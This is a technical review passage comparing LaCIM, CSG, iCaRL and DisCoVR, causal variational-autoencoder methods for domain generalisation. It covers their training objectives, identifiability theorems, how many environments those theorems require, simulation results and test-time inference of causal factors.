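
With K = 1, the weight a[k] / qy is always 1, and the loss is a classification loss plus the usual variational autoencoder loss. The bound on log p(x, y | e) is still valid but generally looser, because the label no longer corrects the encoder's estimate. Sun and colleagues skipped the rewriting in their simulation, which aimed to recover the hidden factors, and gave the label to the encoder directly.

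### CSG: one prior for one environment

Unlike LaCIM, CSG has no environment index. Liu and colleagues fit a single prior p(s, v), where v corresponds to z, to one training environment. When they have several, as in PACS, they pool them into one. CSG therefore cannot use the change from 95% to 85% between the two photographers. It has to rely on the 10% of pooled pictures in which the animal and ground don't match, and its theory requires such exceptions.

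For a single image the objective is the same as LaCIM's without e, but Liu and colleagues derive it differently. They start from a model q(s, v, y | x) that predicts the hidden factors and the label together. Averaged over the labels that an image x can have, the objective is

E[log q(y | x)] + E[ρ · (log p(s, v, x, y) − log q(s, v, y | x))],

where p\* is the true distribution, ρ is the ratio of p\*(y | x) to q(y | x), and the second average is over q(s, v, y | x). The first term is the usual classification loss with the sign reversed, and it is largest when q(y | x) equals p\*(y | x). At that point ρ is 1, and what remains is an ordinary ELBO for the image. Classification and image modelling therefore have the same ideal solution.

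A variant called CSG-ind makes its predictions with the prior p(s) p(v), which removes the correlation. It would seem to need two encoders, one for each prior. Liu and colleagues train only the encoder for the new prior, q⊥(s, v | x), and correct for the difference with the weight r = p(s, v) / (p(s) p(v)). For the first photographer, r is 0.475 / 0.25 = 1.9 for a dog on grass and 0.025 / 0.25 = 0.1 for a dog on snow. The objective becomes

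log π(y | x) + (1 / π(y | x)) · E[ r · p(y | s) · log( p(s) p(v) p(x | s, v) / q⊥(s, v | x) ) ],

with π(y | x) = E[r · p(y | s)] and both averages over q⊥. The values of π need not add up to 1 across the classes, so Liu and colleagues rescale them before measuring accuracy on validation images. The same device works for domain adaptation, with a prior fitted to unlabelled test images in place of p(s) p(v).

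### iCaRL: a prior that depends on the label

iCaRL separates the tasks that LaCIM and CSG combine. It fits a variational autoencoder, then works out which hidden numbers cause the label, and finally trains a classifier on those alone. Lu and colleagues use the prior

p(h | y, e) = [Q(h) / Z(y, e)] · exp[T(h) · λ(y, e)],

where h contains all the hidden numbers and T(h) joins two lists. One list holds each hidden number and its square, as in a Gaussian iVAE. The other is the output of a neural network that takes all the hidden numbers at once, so it can represent dependences between them. For coloured digits there are 10 hidden numbers, and this network has 45 outputs.

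The extra flexibility matters because the prior is conditional on the label, and causes of the label that are independent overall can become dependent once the label is known. Suppose a doctor diagnoses a disease if a photograph shows sign A or sign B, and each sign occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other. Every diagnosed patient without sign A has sign B, but only half of the diagnosed patients with sign A also have sign B. A product of separate priors for A and B cannot represent this dependence.

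The neural network makes Z(y, e) too hard to compute, since it is an integral over every possible h. Without Z, one cannot train the prior by maximising the ELBO, because the network could raise the score of every h at once. Lu and colleagues use score matching instead, which compares the slopes of two log-densities. The prior's parameters minimise

E‖∇ₕ log q(h | x, y, e) − ∇ₕ log p(h | y, e)‖².

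The normalising constant Z does not depend on h, so it does not affect the slope of log p(h | y, e) with respect to h. After integration by parts, the score-matching loss requires only the first and second derivatives of log p(h | y, e). Each training step combines this loss with the ELBO. Gradients from the ELBO update the encoder and decoder with the prior held fixed, and gradients from the score-matching loss update the prior with the encoder held fixed.

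The prior that minimises the score-matching loss is the average of the encoder's distributions over all images with the same label and environment, which is a sensible target. But the loss cannot reach zero unless the encoder gives all those images the same distribution, in which case its output does not otherwise depend on the image. In their proof that training recovers the true parameters, Lu and colleagues argue that the loss does reach zero, but that step does not hold as written.

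Unlike LaCIM, iCaRL keeps the label as an input to the encoder, and uses the encoder's mean as its estimate of h for each training image. It then tests every pair of hidden numbers for independence, once across all images and once given the label. If the dependence is stronger given the label, as with signs A and B, the method counts both numbers as causes. This test requires at least two causes. If no pair qualifies, Lu and colleagues compare each hidden number with the label and the environment. For instance, if a number varies with both, and the label no longer depends on the environment once that number is known, they take the number to be a cause. When a pattern fits either causal direction, they use additional algorithms to guess the direction.

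The pairwise rule can also select a factor that is merely correlated with a cause. Suppose a ruler appears in 90% of the photographs that show sign A and 10% of the others, and is independent of sign B across all patients. Among diagnosed patients, the ruler appears in 90% of photographs without sign B, since all of these show sign A, but in only 50% of those with sign B. The ruler and sign B therefore pass the test, although the ruler does not affect the diagnosis. Lu and colleagues look for a set in which every pair passes. This excludes a set containing A, B and the ruler, because the dependence between the ruler and A does not grow, but a set containing only B and the ruler qualifies, as does one containing only A and B. Their graph allows such correlations, so the rule is unreliable even when the autoencoder has recovered the hidden numbers perfectly.

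The last step trains a classifier w on the selected numbers by ordinary empirical risk minimisation, with the loss summed over the training environments. Because the representation is already fixed, iCaRL avoids the nested optimisation of IRM.

### Does LaCIM ignore the correlation within an environment?

Lu and colleagues object that LaCIM treats s and z as independent within an environment, which does not match LaCIM's causal graph. But if the training procedure does treat them as independent, the fitted model cannot represent that dogs and grass tend to appear together in one photographer's pictures.

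In their theory, Sun and colleagues define the prior as a mixture over the values of the confounder,

pᵉ(s, z) = Σᵣ pᵉ(cᵣ) pᵉ(s | cᵣ) pᵉ(z | cᵣ),

so s and z are independent only for a given value of c, such as a sunny morning.

The objection is largely correct about the training procedure, however. In the appendix to the 2020 version, Sun and colleagues specify a Gaussian prior whose means and variances depend only on the environment index e. Its covariance matrix is diagonal, so all the components are independent once e is fixed. They describe this prior for their experiment on brain scans and use the same design for the one on cats and dogs. Additional networks reshape the Gaussian samples, which could make the components of s depend on one another, but these networks appear to act on s and z separately.

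For the coloured digits, the appendix describes an alternative without a prior network, in which networks specific to each environment convert s and z into standard Gaussian noise. Sun and colleagues justify this by saying that any distribution can be transformed into such noise. This holds if s and z are transformed jointly, but their networks transform each separately, and separate invertible transformations cannot remove a dependence between two variables. So this alternative also requires s and z to be independent within an environment. The 2021 version reports the same accuracies and parameter counts, so unless the published code departs from the appendix, it used these priors too.

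Sun and colleagues criticise earlier models, including the iVAE, for holding the confounder fixed and so failing to explain a correlation within a single data set, but their own implementation has the same limitation.

In the cats and dogs example, the restriction removes the only difference between the environments. Both photographers take as many pictures of dogs as of cats, and as many on grass as on snow, so a prior that treats animal and ground as independent gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25% for both photographers. The true figures for the first photographer are 47.5% each for dogs on grass and cats on snow, and 2.5% each for the other two.

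The model could still fit these data if z instead recorded whether the ground matches the animal. The probability of a match is 95% for one photographer and 85% for the other, regardless of the animal, and the decoder could work out the ground from s and z. Then s would still represent the animal, and predictions would not suffer. But nothing guarantees that training finds this solution, including LaCIM's recovery theorem, which assumes the mixture prior.

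Lu and colleagues take iCaRL's higher accuracy on a set of photographs to confirm their objection. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of the prior, since the methods also differ in how they use the label and select the causal factors. A more direct test would change only LaCIM's prior, replacing the diagonal Gaussian with a Gaussian mixture that has one component for each value of c. This would be a small change, because the objective requires only the value of log p(s, z | e), which is easy to compute for such a mixture.

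### What training requires in practice

All three methods have to reconstruct images, including details unrelated to the label. For photographs, Lu and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, as the encoder and a reversed version of it as the decoder.

A tiny improvement in reconstruction can also outweigh all the evidence from the label and the environments about which factor is causal. In iCaRL's experiments, a coloured digit consists of 1,568 numbers (28 by 28 pixels in two colour channels), and the decoder's variance is 0.01. An error of 0.1 in every number therefore adds 784 nats to the loss. Guessing between two equally likely labels adds only 0.69 nats, and the mismatch from treating the ground as the cause of the label added 0.014 nats in the earlier example.

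Liu and colleagues therefore multiply the second term of CSG's objective by a factor α below 1. The objective becomes α × ELBO + (1 − α) × log q(y | x). A model that fits the data perfectly is still optimal, but real networks do not, so α determines how much accuracy in modelling the images they give up for accuracy in predicting the labels. At α = 0 the objective reduces to empirical risk minimisation, which allows the model to use the background. Liu and colleagues select models using validation images from the training environment, where relying on the background still improves accuracy.

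Training LaCIM and iCaRL also requires a label for the environment each image came from. This label may be the camera or hospital that produced the image, but sometimes the researcher has to create the environments. For the brain scans, Sun and colleagues split the patients by age or by their level of the protein tau. In the age split, the average patient ages in the two training environments were 69 and 73, so the priors may have differed little. The whole data set held 317 scans, for a network with 37.8 million parameters.

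When the causal graph does not fit the data, the objective may need changes as well. In the coloured digits with flipped labels, the colour follows the label, which LaCIM's graph does not allow. For these data Sun and colleagues used one encoder for s in all environments and kept separate ones for z. They also added the penalty

(γ / 2m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖ȳᵢ − ȳⱼ‖²,

where m is the number of training environments, ȳᵢ is the average predicted label in environment i, and γ sets the strength. The penalty suits the digits because both labels are about equally common in each environment. It would do harm if, say, one hospital had many more sick patients than another. The shared encoder is a compromise too, since inferring s from an ambiguous image should depend on the environment's prior.

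### A variant from 2026

A decoder that receives two hidden factors may reconstruct the image from one and leave the other with no information. Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* with a model called DisCoVR. It has a shared code, meant to hold the same kind of information in every environment, and a specific code, which depends on the environment. One decoder reconstructs the image from the shared code alone, and another uses both codes, so the shared code has to carry useful information.

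DisCoVR gives the shared code a standard Gaussian prior. The specific code has a Gaussian prior centred on the average of the shared codes in its environment, so the two codes are linked by environment rather than image by image. DisCoVR also trains a classifier to predict the environment from the reconstruction based on the shared code. Training alternates between improving this classifier and adjusting the encoders and decoders so that it fails.

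Slavutsky and colleagues acknowledge that the two codes are dependent once the image is known, but infer them separately because a Gaussian encoder with a full covariance matrix would require too much computation in high dimensions. They show that the resulting loss in the bound is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution for the shared code and the true distribution given the image, the environment and the specific code.

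DisCoVR has no separate label predictor, and its shared code cannot simply replace s. LaCIM allows the distribution of s to change between environments, whereas DisCoVR tries to remove all information about the environment from the shared code. If 70% of one photographer's animals are dogs, compared with 50% of another's, the species helps identify who took the picture. The classifier would then remove information about the species from the shared code, even though the label depends on the species.

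## When the causal factor can be recovered from data

A generative model can reproduce the distribution of images x and labels y perfectly and still have the wrong hidden factors. Identifiability rules this out. Let θ denote the model's decoder, label predictor and priors. The model is identifiable if any two versions θ and θ̃ with p_θ(x, y | e) = p_θ̃(x, y | e) in every training environment e also have the same hidden factors.

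The definition of "the same" has to allow some differences between representations, because data cannot determine whether the model stores an animal's size in inches or centimetres, or in its third or fifth hidden number. Each theorem therefore specifies a class of harmless transformations. For domain generalisation, this class must exclude any transformation that mixes the spurious factor z into the causal factor s.

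### A rotation that leaves the pictures unchanged

Suppose a picture depends on two independent hidden numbers, h₁ for the animal's shape and h₂ for the ground, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Now define

h₁′ = (h₁ + h₂) / √2 and h₂′ = (h₂ − h₁) / √2.

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Because the Gaussian cloud is round, h₁′ and h₂′ are again independent standard Gaussians. A second decoder that undoes the rotation and then applies the first decoder will produce the same pictures with the same probabilities. An ordinary variational autoencoder fits the data equally well with either decoder, but in the second model each hidden number is an equal mix of shape and ground.

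The problem extends beyond Gaussians. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves that for any prior with independent latent variables, infinitely many transformations preserve the prior while making every new variable depend on every old one. Without labels or further assumptions, no algorithm is guaranteed to recover the original variables.

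Labels remove some of this ambiguity. If the label depends only on h₁, then in the rotated model it depends on h₁′ − h₂′, and a predictor that receives only h₁′ cannot reproduce the label. Liu and colleagues use this argument to explain why their theorem for CSG is compatible with the impossibility result. CSG has no arrow from the background to the label, and they try to recover s only as a whole.

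Changes in the prior between environments also help. Suppose the shapes vary more in a second environment, so that h₁ has variance 4 while h₂ still has variance 1. The rotated numbers then each have variance 2.5, and their correlation is −0.6. If the model's prior must treat the hidden numbers as independent within each environment, the rotated version no longer fits. Both the change and the restriction are necessary. A prior that allowed correlations could fit the rotated numbers, and if both variances had risen to 4, the rotated numbers would still be uncorrelated.

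### How environments supply equations

LaCIM and iCaRL both extend the argument behind the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE). That argument applies to exponential-family priors, the form the iVAE uses, in which only the weights λ on the functions T change between environments. These functions are called statistics, and a Gaussian has k = 2 of them for each hidden number h, namely h and h².

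The first step removes the noise. If x = f(h) + ε with independent noise ε, the characteristic function of x (the Fourier transform of its density) is the product of those of f(h) and ε. If the noise's characteristic function is almost never zero, dividing by it gives the characteristic function of f(h). Two models with the same noise distribution and the same distribution of images therefore also have the same distribution of noise-free images.

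Next, compare environment e with a reference environment 0. The log-density of a clean picture includes a term for how much the decoder stretches space, but this term is the same in both environments. Subtracting leaves

log pᵉ(x) − log p⁰(x) = Σⱼ Tⱼ(h(x)) · [λⱼ(e) − λⱼ(0)] + constant,

where h(x) stands for the hidden numbers that produce x. A rival model gives an expression of the same form, and the two must agree for every picture. Each environment after the first thus supplies one linear equation. With as many independent equations as statistics, one can solve for T(h) = A·T̃(h̃) + b, where A is an invertible matrix.

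At this point the hidden numbers could still be mixed. If smoothness conditions hold and each hidden number has at least two statistics, A must match each hidden number with exactly one in the rival model. For Gaussians, h̃ and h̃² must both be linear combinations of h, h² and a constant, which is possible only if h̃ is a rescaled and shifted copy of h.

### LaCIM: invertible mechanisms and diverse environments

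In their main theorem, Sun and colleagues make the following assumptions:

- **Additive noise:** x = f_x(s, z) + ε_x and y = f_y(s) + ε_y, where both noises have characteristic functions that are almost never zero.
- **Invertibility:** f_x and f_y are both invertible, and f_x has continuous first and second derivatives.
- **Exponential-family priors:** the confounder c takes R values. Given c, the factors s and z are independent, with smooth and linearly independent statistics and with weights that depend on c and e.
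- **Rich statistics:** the values of the statistics fill some open region, which makes it possible to separate the mixture over c into its components.
- **Diverse environments:** two tables have full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others. One lists the probability of each value of c in each of the m training environments. The other lists the differences in the weights, with a row for every combination of c and e.

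If two such models agree on p(x, y) in all m environments, then

T̃ˢ(s̃) = Mₛ·Tˢ(s) + aₛ and T̃ᶻ(z̃) = M_z·Tᶻ(z) + a_z,

where Mₛ and M_z only reorder the entries. The learned s therefore contains nothing of z, and both models give the same label probabilities for a clean picture.

Sun and colleagues describe the first three conditions as easy to satisfy, but invertibility rules out many cases. If f_x is invertible, a clean picture reveals every hidden factor. This can fail when a dog is half hidden by a hedge, if its hind legs count as part of s. If f_y is invertible, the label, apart from noise, reveals all of s. This fails completely for the labels "cat" and "dog", and it fails even for some numerical labels. For example, if s consists of a dog's height and girth and y is its weight, a tall thin dog and a short fat one can have the same y.

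If f_y is invertible, part of the result holds without the diversity condition. Two models that fit the data must agree on the noise-free label for the same clean image, so f_y(s) = f̃_y(s̃). Inverting f̃_y gives s̃ as a function of s alone. A single environment is therefore enough to keep z out of s̃, provided that every combination of s and z can occur. Diverse environments also make it possible to separate the individual components of s and to recover z.

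### CSG: one environment with some exceptions

Liu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a single environment, with v in place of z. They assume x = f(s, v) + μ, where μ is independent noise and f is invertible. The label is either a number, y = g(s) + ν, or a class with probabilities g(s). The function g must be injective, meaning different values of s give different values of g(s). Both f and g must have bounded derivatives up to the third order. The log-density log p(s, v) and its first two derivatives must be bounded in both the true model and the learned one. The image noise must either shrink to zero or have a characteristic function that is nonzero almost everywhere.

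Under these conditions, a model whose p(x, y) equals the true distribution has a causal factor s̃ = Φ(s), where Φ is continuous, has a continuous inverse and does not depend on v. This conclusion is weaker than LaCIM's. Φ may mix the components of s, and the learned v may contain information about s. For example, the model could learn v + s in place of v.

The bound on log p(s, v) excludes data in which every desk is in an office and every bed is in a bedroom, where the word "desk" could equally well mean the room. When one factor determines the other, all the probability lies on a thin subset of the possible combinations, so the log-density is unbounded. A bounded log-density guarantees that every combination occurs, however rarely. Taken literally, the condition also excludes Gaussian priors, because their log-density falls without limit in the tails, but restricting the factors to a bounded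 region would avoid this.

Unlike LaCIM's main theorem, this one covers class labels, but it limits how many dimensions s can have. With K classes, the probabilities g(s) consist of K − 1 free numbers, so an injective and continuous g allows s at most K − 1 dimensions. For cats and dogs, s would be a single number that corresponds one-to-one with the probability of the label "dog". All the animals that a photographer is certain to label "dog" would have the same s, and any difference in build between them would belong to v.

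A label predictor that takes 32 numbers and distinguishes two classes cannot be injective. The learned s can therefore contain information about the ground as well as the animal, as long as the predictor ignores the ground. The theorem's conclusion would then be false, but predictions on clear pictures would not suffer.

The invertibility of f also excludes one of the paper's examples. To show that inference can depend on the prior, Liu and colleagues use Schröder's stairs, a drawing that can be interpreted as a staircase seen from above or from below. Two different scenes produce the same drawing, so no function could recover the scene from it.

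### iCaRL: pairs of labels and environments

iCaRL does not need an invertible label function, because its prior p(h | y, e) depends on the label. The label therefore plays the same part as the environment in the argument above: each pair (y, e) has its own prior and supplies its own equation.

For their first theorem, Lu and colleagues assume x = f(h) + ε, with an injective f and the usual condition on the noise. Each hidden number has at least two twice-differentiable statistics. If k now denotes the total number of statistics, including the outputs of the network that represents dependences, there must be k + 1 distinct pairs (y, e) for which the k × k matrix with columns

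λ((y, e)ʲ) − λ((y, e)⁰), j = 1, …, k,

is invertible. The theorem then guarantees recovery of the hidden numbers up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. It leaves the question of which of them cause the label to the independence tests.

A continuous outcome can supply any number of pairs, and Lu and colleagues note that the environment may then be unnecessary. But the theorem excludes an outcome that fixes one of the hidden numbers exactly, because that number would then have no density given the outcome.

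iCaRL's flexible prior creates a further difficulty because it does not require the hidden numbers to be independent, and that requirement is why the mixed model failed to fit in the rotation example. The log-density of a rotated Gaussian contains products such as h₁h₂. iCaRL's network is piecewise linear, so it cannot represent these products exactly, and the mixed model still does not fit perfectly. But a large enough network of this type can approximate any dependence, which Lu and colleagues present as an advantage. Ten hidden numbers have 45 such products, and the network for the coloured digits has 45 outputs, so a thoroughly mixed model could come extremely close to a perfect fit.

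### Counting the environments

LaCIM's diversity condition implies that

m ≥ R and mR ≥ kq + 1,

where q is the number of dimensions in s or z, whichever needs more statistics, and k is the number of statistics per dimension. The first inequality holds because a table with R independent columns needs at least R rows. The second holds because there are mR combinations of c and e, one of which serves as the reference.

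With two environments, R is at most 2 and mR at most 4, so kq cannot exceed 3. That allows one Gaussian dimension in s and one in z. Ten Gaussian dimensions in each would require mR to be at least 21, which takes at least five environments. The image experiments fall well short of these numbers.

| Experiment | Hidden numbers | Needed for the theorem | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaCIM, coloured digits | 32 in s and 32 in z | mR ≥ 65, so at least 9 environments | 2 environments |
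| LaCIM, brain scans | 64 in s and 64 in z | mR ≥ 129, so at least 12 environments | 2 environments |
| iCaRL, coloured digits | 10 in total | at least 21 label–environment pairs, or 66 with the network's 45 outputs | 4 pairs |

The LaCIM rows assume Gaussian priors. For the cat and dog images, Sun and colleagues used the same network design as for the brain scans, which suggests that each factor again has 64 dimensions. If so, the run with 8 environments does not meet the required count, while the run with 14 does if the confounder has at least ten values.

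Even these requirements may be too lenient. In their 2020 proof, Sun and colleagues separate the mixture over c by treating the distribution of pictures for a given c as identical in every environment. That leaves only R distinct priors, so R must be at least kq + 1, and m must be at least as large. The coloured digits would need 65 environments.

Having enough environments does not guarantee enough variety. Suppose hospitals differ only in the average age of their patients, and the weights of the prior change linearly with age. The differences in weights between hospitals all point in the same direction, so even a hundred hospitals give only one independent equation. Sun and colleagues argue that such failures occur only when the weights fall in a set of measure zero, but their argument requires the environments to vary in about as many ways as there are weights. For the brain scans, they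 describe each environment by nine attributes, such as age, sex and tau level, while the two factors together have 256 weights.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has a similar limit. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) analyses a linear model with Gaussian features and shows that IRM needs more environments than there are spurious features. Otherwise, IRM can generally find a combination of spurious features that passes its test and lowers the training error.

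For example, suppose two spurious features have averages (3, 1) for dogs in the first environment and (1, 3) in the second, with the signs reversed for cats and the same variance everywhere. The sum of the two features averages 4 for dogs and −4 for cats in both environments, so it appears stable. In a third environment where the averages for dogs are (−3, −1), a classifier that used this sum would mistake dogs for cats.

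With 32 spurious features, linear IRM would need 33 environments, while LaCIM, by its published count, would need 9. LaCIM needs fewer because it assumes much more about the priors and the labels. For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a classifier can come very close to satisfying IRM's condition and still behave like one trained by empirical risk minimisation when the test environment is different enough from the training environments.

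All these conditions are sufficient for recovery, but except for the linear result on IRM, nobody has shown that they are necessary. A model that does not meet the required count may therefore still find the right factors, perhaps because the network design or training procedure favours them. In that case, the theorem cannot explain the model's success.

### Does approximation extend the result to class labels?

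Sun and colleagues address class labels in a second theorem. They assume that p(x | s, z) and p(y | s) are smooth and that the prior given c satisfies a mild smoothness condition. They argue that, under these assumptions, for any ε > 0 some identifiable model of the earlier kind matches the true distribution of images and labels to within ε in every training environment. They call the original model "asymptotically" identifiable.

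A model can be unidentifiable even when identifiable models lie arbitrarily close to it. In the rotation example, the rotated model fits perfectly when both hidden numbers have variance 1 in both environments. If we raise the variance of h₁ in the second environment to 1.01, or even 1.0001, this rotation no longer fits exactly. The equal-variance model is ambiguous, although arbitrarily small changes to it can remove the ambiguity.

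The approximation replaces the label "dog", coded as 1, with a softened label such as 0.9997. The decimals carry information about s in the approximating model, but a real label has no decimals. A softened label for two classes also amounts to a single number, so f_y can be invertible only if s has one dimension.

Another problem is that the proof lets the number of statistics k grow without limit to approximate a general prior ever more closely. R cannot exceed m, so mR is at most m². For a fixed number of environments, the approximating models must eventually violate the counting condition in the first theorem, unless the true prior is simple.

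### Exact fits and finite data

The theorems all assume models that fit the data distribution exactly, which requires unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Lu and colleagues state this assumption for iCaRL. Their consistency theorem also requires that the encoder be able to represent the true posterior, which a Gaussian encoder generally can't do when the decoder is nonlinear. They reply that an image has so many more pixels than latent variables that the posterior will be narrow anyway. That is a reasonable answer to the concern about noise within an image, but it doesn't help if there are too few images.

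In the rotation example, the amount of data needed to identify the true model depends heavily on the variance of h₁ in the second environment, even though an identifiability theorem makes no distinction between variances of 4 and 1.01. When the variance is 4, the best rotated model loses 0.22 nats per clear picture from that environment. At that rate, the 127 scans in one of LaCIM's brain-scan environments would favour the true model by about 28 nats, which is overwhelming evidence. When the variance is 1.01, the loss is about 0.000012 nats per picture, and it would take some 80,000 pictures to reach a difference of one nat, or odds of 2.7 to 1.

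The same applies to CSG's exceptions. If one desk in 10,000 stands outside an office, the prior can satisfy the theorem's condition. But a sample of 1,000 desks has a 90% chance of containing no exceptions, in which case the desk and the office are indistinguishable. Liu and colleagues extend their theorem to small but nonzero image noise, but they still assume infinite data.

### Tests with known hidden factors

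In simulations, researchers can compare the learned factors with the true ones. The usual measure is the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each true factor with a different learned one so that the correlations are as high as possible, then averages those correlations. A perfect match scores 1. The 45-degree rotation, in which each learned factor is half shape and half ground, scores 0.71.

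For LaCIM, Sun and colleagues randomly generated five data sets, in which s, z and y each had two dimensions and x had four, and trained on each data set 20 times. The average score for s was 0.71 when they pooled the environments and 0.84 when they divided the same total number of samples into either three or five labelled environments. The average score for z was 0.41 with pooling, 0.63 with three environments and 0.71 with five. In the published version, with 100 runs, five environments did better than three, and both did better than pooling.

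Recording the environments clearly helped, and the model recovered the causal factor better than the spurious one, though a score of 0.84 for s still leaves room for some mixing. The test was easier than the real task in one respect, since the encoder received the label, which here consisted of two numbers generated from s. But it was harder than the theorem allows for, because the simulated confounder was continuous and the amount of noise in x depended on s and z.

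Lu and colleagues first tested iCaRL on a problem with two hidden numbers. The first was the cause of the outcome, and the second was the outcome plus noise. A random neural network turned the two into ten observed numbers. The standard deviation of the noise was 0.2 and 2 in the training environments and 100 in the test environment. In plots, the recovered numbers closely matched the true ones. However, the outcome had no noise of its own, so it was equal to the causal number. The encoder received the outcome as an input, so it could have recovered the cause by copying the outcome. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the outcome fixes the causal number exactly.

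When the outcome was missing at test time, iCaRL's mean squared error rose from 0.29 in training to 28. The error of a version with an ordinary variational autoencoder rose from 0.26 to 1,175, with very large differences between runs. In that version, the independence tests usually selected either all the hidden numbers as causes or none. The comparison favours iCaRL's prior, but iCaRL still did much worse than always guessing zero, which would have given an error of about 1 because the outcome had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The recovered causal number must still have contained a lot of the spurious one.

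A second simulation, with two hidden numbers that both caused the outcome and 1,000 samples from each of four environments, gives better support. Lu and colleagues compared iCaRL's autoencoder with an ordinary autoencoder, the iVAE, and ICE-BeeM, a related model whose prior allows only limited dependences. Only iCaRL's autoencoder recovered the two numbers up to their order and a separate transformation of each, as expected if the dependence between causes given the outcome matters.

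The true hidden numbers for the coloured digits are unknown, so Lu and colleagues trained each model several times from different random starting points and correlated the results. iCaRL's autoencoder was the most consistent, even though the data supplied only 4 of the 66 pairs that the theorem requires. Consistency is weaker evidence than a match with the true numbers, because two runs can produce the same mixture of them. In the digits they display, though, changing a number that iCaRL had selected as a cause altered the shape but not the colour, while changing one it had classed as an effect altered only the colour.

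## Predicting in an environment that was not in the training data

Even if the model has learned the right hidden factors, decoder and label predictor, to classify a new image x it must still infer the causal factor s. This inference requires the prior p(s, z | e), which is unknown for a new environment. An encoder trained on the old environments does not solve this problem, because its outputs already reflect the priors of those environments.

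For example, a blurred photograph might show an animal on snow. The decoder gives the image a likelihood of 0.5 if the animal is a dog and 0.4 if it is a cat. In the pooled pictures of the two training photographers, dogs on snow make up 5% and cats on snow 45%. The probability of a dog is therefore 0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.4), or 12%. If both combinations were equally common, it would be 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%. For the test photographer the two frequencies are reversed, so the probability is 0.225 / 0.245, or 92%.

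The image itself favours a dog by only 5 to 4, while the training prior favours a cat by 9 to 1. A model that uses the training prior therefore predicts "cat", which is wrong for 92% of such pictures from the test photographer, even though the model has learned both mechanisms perfectly. The remedies are to omit the prior, replace it with a more neutral one, or estimate it from pictures taken in the new environment.

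### Causal invariance and inference invariance

Liu and colleagues assume that p(x | s, v) and p(y | s) stay the same across environments and only the prior p(s, v) changes. They call this causal invariance and contrast it with inference invariance, the assumption that hidden factors are inferred from an image in the same way in every environment. Invariant risk minimisation and most domain adaptation methods rely on inference invariance, since they use one feature extractor for all environments.

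The usual examples in favour of inference invariance are finding an object's position in an image and extracting the fundamental frequency from a sound recording. In both cases the data determine the hidden quantity almost completely, so the prior has no influence and inference invariance follows from causal invariance. Inference invariance fails for the blurred animal, where the correct probability of a dog ranges from 12% to 92% even though the decoder never changes. Causal invariance is therefore the safer assumption, but the difference matters only for ambiguous pictures.

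### Searching for the factors that best explain the image

LaCIM leaves the training prior out. For each test image, Sun and colleagues look for the hidden factors that solve

max over s and z of log p(x | s, z) + λₛ‖s‖² + λ_z‖z‖²,

and then choose the label with the highest p(y | s). The search needs no environment index. For the blurred photograph it returns a dog on snow, since 0.5 exceeds 0.4. That answer is right for 92% of such pictures from the test photographer, but for only 12% of those from the training photographers.

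The search also discards uncertainty, because it keeps only the single best explanation of the picture. If that explanation is a dog, the label predictor is as confident as it would be for a sharp picture. The search can also overlook several good explanations that agree on the label. Suppose a picture fits a dog in one pose with likelihood 0.5 and a cat in each of three poses with likelihood 0.4, and all four possibilities are equally common. The animal is a cat with probability 1.2 / 1.7, or 71%, but the search returns the dog.

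The norm terms in the formula should be subtracted, not added. Sun and colleagues include them to keep s and z at a reasonable scale, but with positive λₛ and λ_z, maximising the expression as printed favours large values. LaCIM's decoder for coloured digits produces pixel values between 0 and 1, so the squared reconstruction error is bounded while the norm terms can grow without limit. With a squared-error likelihood, the printed expression therefore has no maximum. Lu and colleagues adopt the same search for iCaRL and also add the norm terms.

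This is probably a misprint and not what the programs compute. In the appendix to the 2020 version, Sun and colleagues give the objective as log p(x | s, z) alone and list a weight decay of 0.0002, which pulls the hidden factors gently towards zero. With minus signs, the norm terms equal the logarithm of a Gaussian prior centred on zero, up to a constant. Maximum a posteriori estimation finds the most probable hidden factors given the image and a prior. Sun and colleagues say their search differs from this because the posterior varies between environments and the decoder doesn't. But with the signs corrected, the search is maximum a posteriori estimation with one fixed prior, in which s and z are independent.

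The search is slow compared with an ordinary classifier, which passes each image through its network once. The 2020 appendix specifies 50 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser. Each step runs the decoder forward and backward, so each image needs at least 100 passes through the decoder, and more if the search refines several starting points. Sun and colleagues chose 50 steps to save time. In the run on coloured digits that they plot, test accuracy kept rising as the search went on.

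Fifty steps may also be too few for the search to get far. With a learning rate of 0.002, an Adam step usually changes each hidden number by at most about 0.002, so fifty steps can move it by about 0.1. For coloured digits, which have 64 hidden numbers, that is a distance of at most about 0.8, while two random points from a standard Gaussian in 64 dimensions are typically about 11 apart.

The starting points therefore matter a lot. The method in the 2020 appendix draws them from the encoders of the training environments. For the blurred photograph, most of these points would represent a cat on snow, so the training priors would influence the prediction again. The 2021 paper describes drawing candidates from a standard Gaussian and starting from the one with the highest objective. This avoids the training priors, but a random candidate is unlikely to be close to the right answer in so many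 dimensions. iCaRL starts from the hidden numbers of training pictures, and only 5% of the pictures in the example would show dogs on snow.

Lu and colleagues argue that noise in the image will hardly affect the search, because the likelihood of a high-dimensional image is concentrated around the true hidden numbers. If they are right, the prior hardly matters either, and an accurate encoder would give the same answer in one pass. The search could still help by correcting an encoder that is inaccurate for unusual images, if the decoder can reproduce combinations it has rarely seen.

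### Replacing the prior

In CSG-ind, Liu and colleagues replace the training prior with p(s) p(v), the product of the separate distributions of s and v. Half the training animals are dogs and half the pictures show snow, so each combination of animal and ground has a probability of 25%, and the blurred animal has a 56% probability of being a dog. Unlike LaCIM's search, CSG-ind keeps the uncertainty about the hidden factors by averaging over their possible values.

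Liu and colleagues justify the product as a description of a randomised experiment, such as one in which a coin toss decides where each animal stands. They also note that it has higher entropy than the original prior, so using it means assuming less about the new environment.

The product removes the correlation but keeps the class frequencies from the training data. If only 20% of the training animals had been dogs, CSG-ind would give the blurred animal a probability of 0.10 / 0.42, or 24%, of being a dog. It would therefore predict "cat", while an ideal version of LaCIM's search would still predict "dog". Which prediction is better depends on whether dogs are also rare in the new environment.

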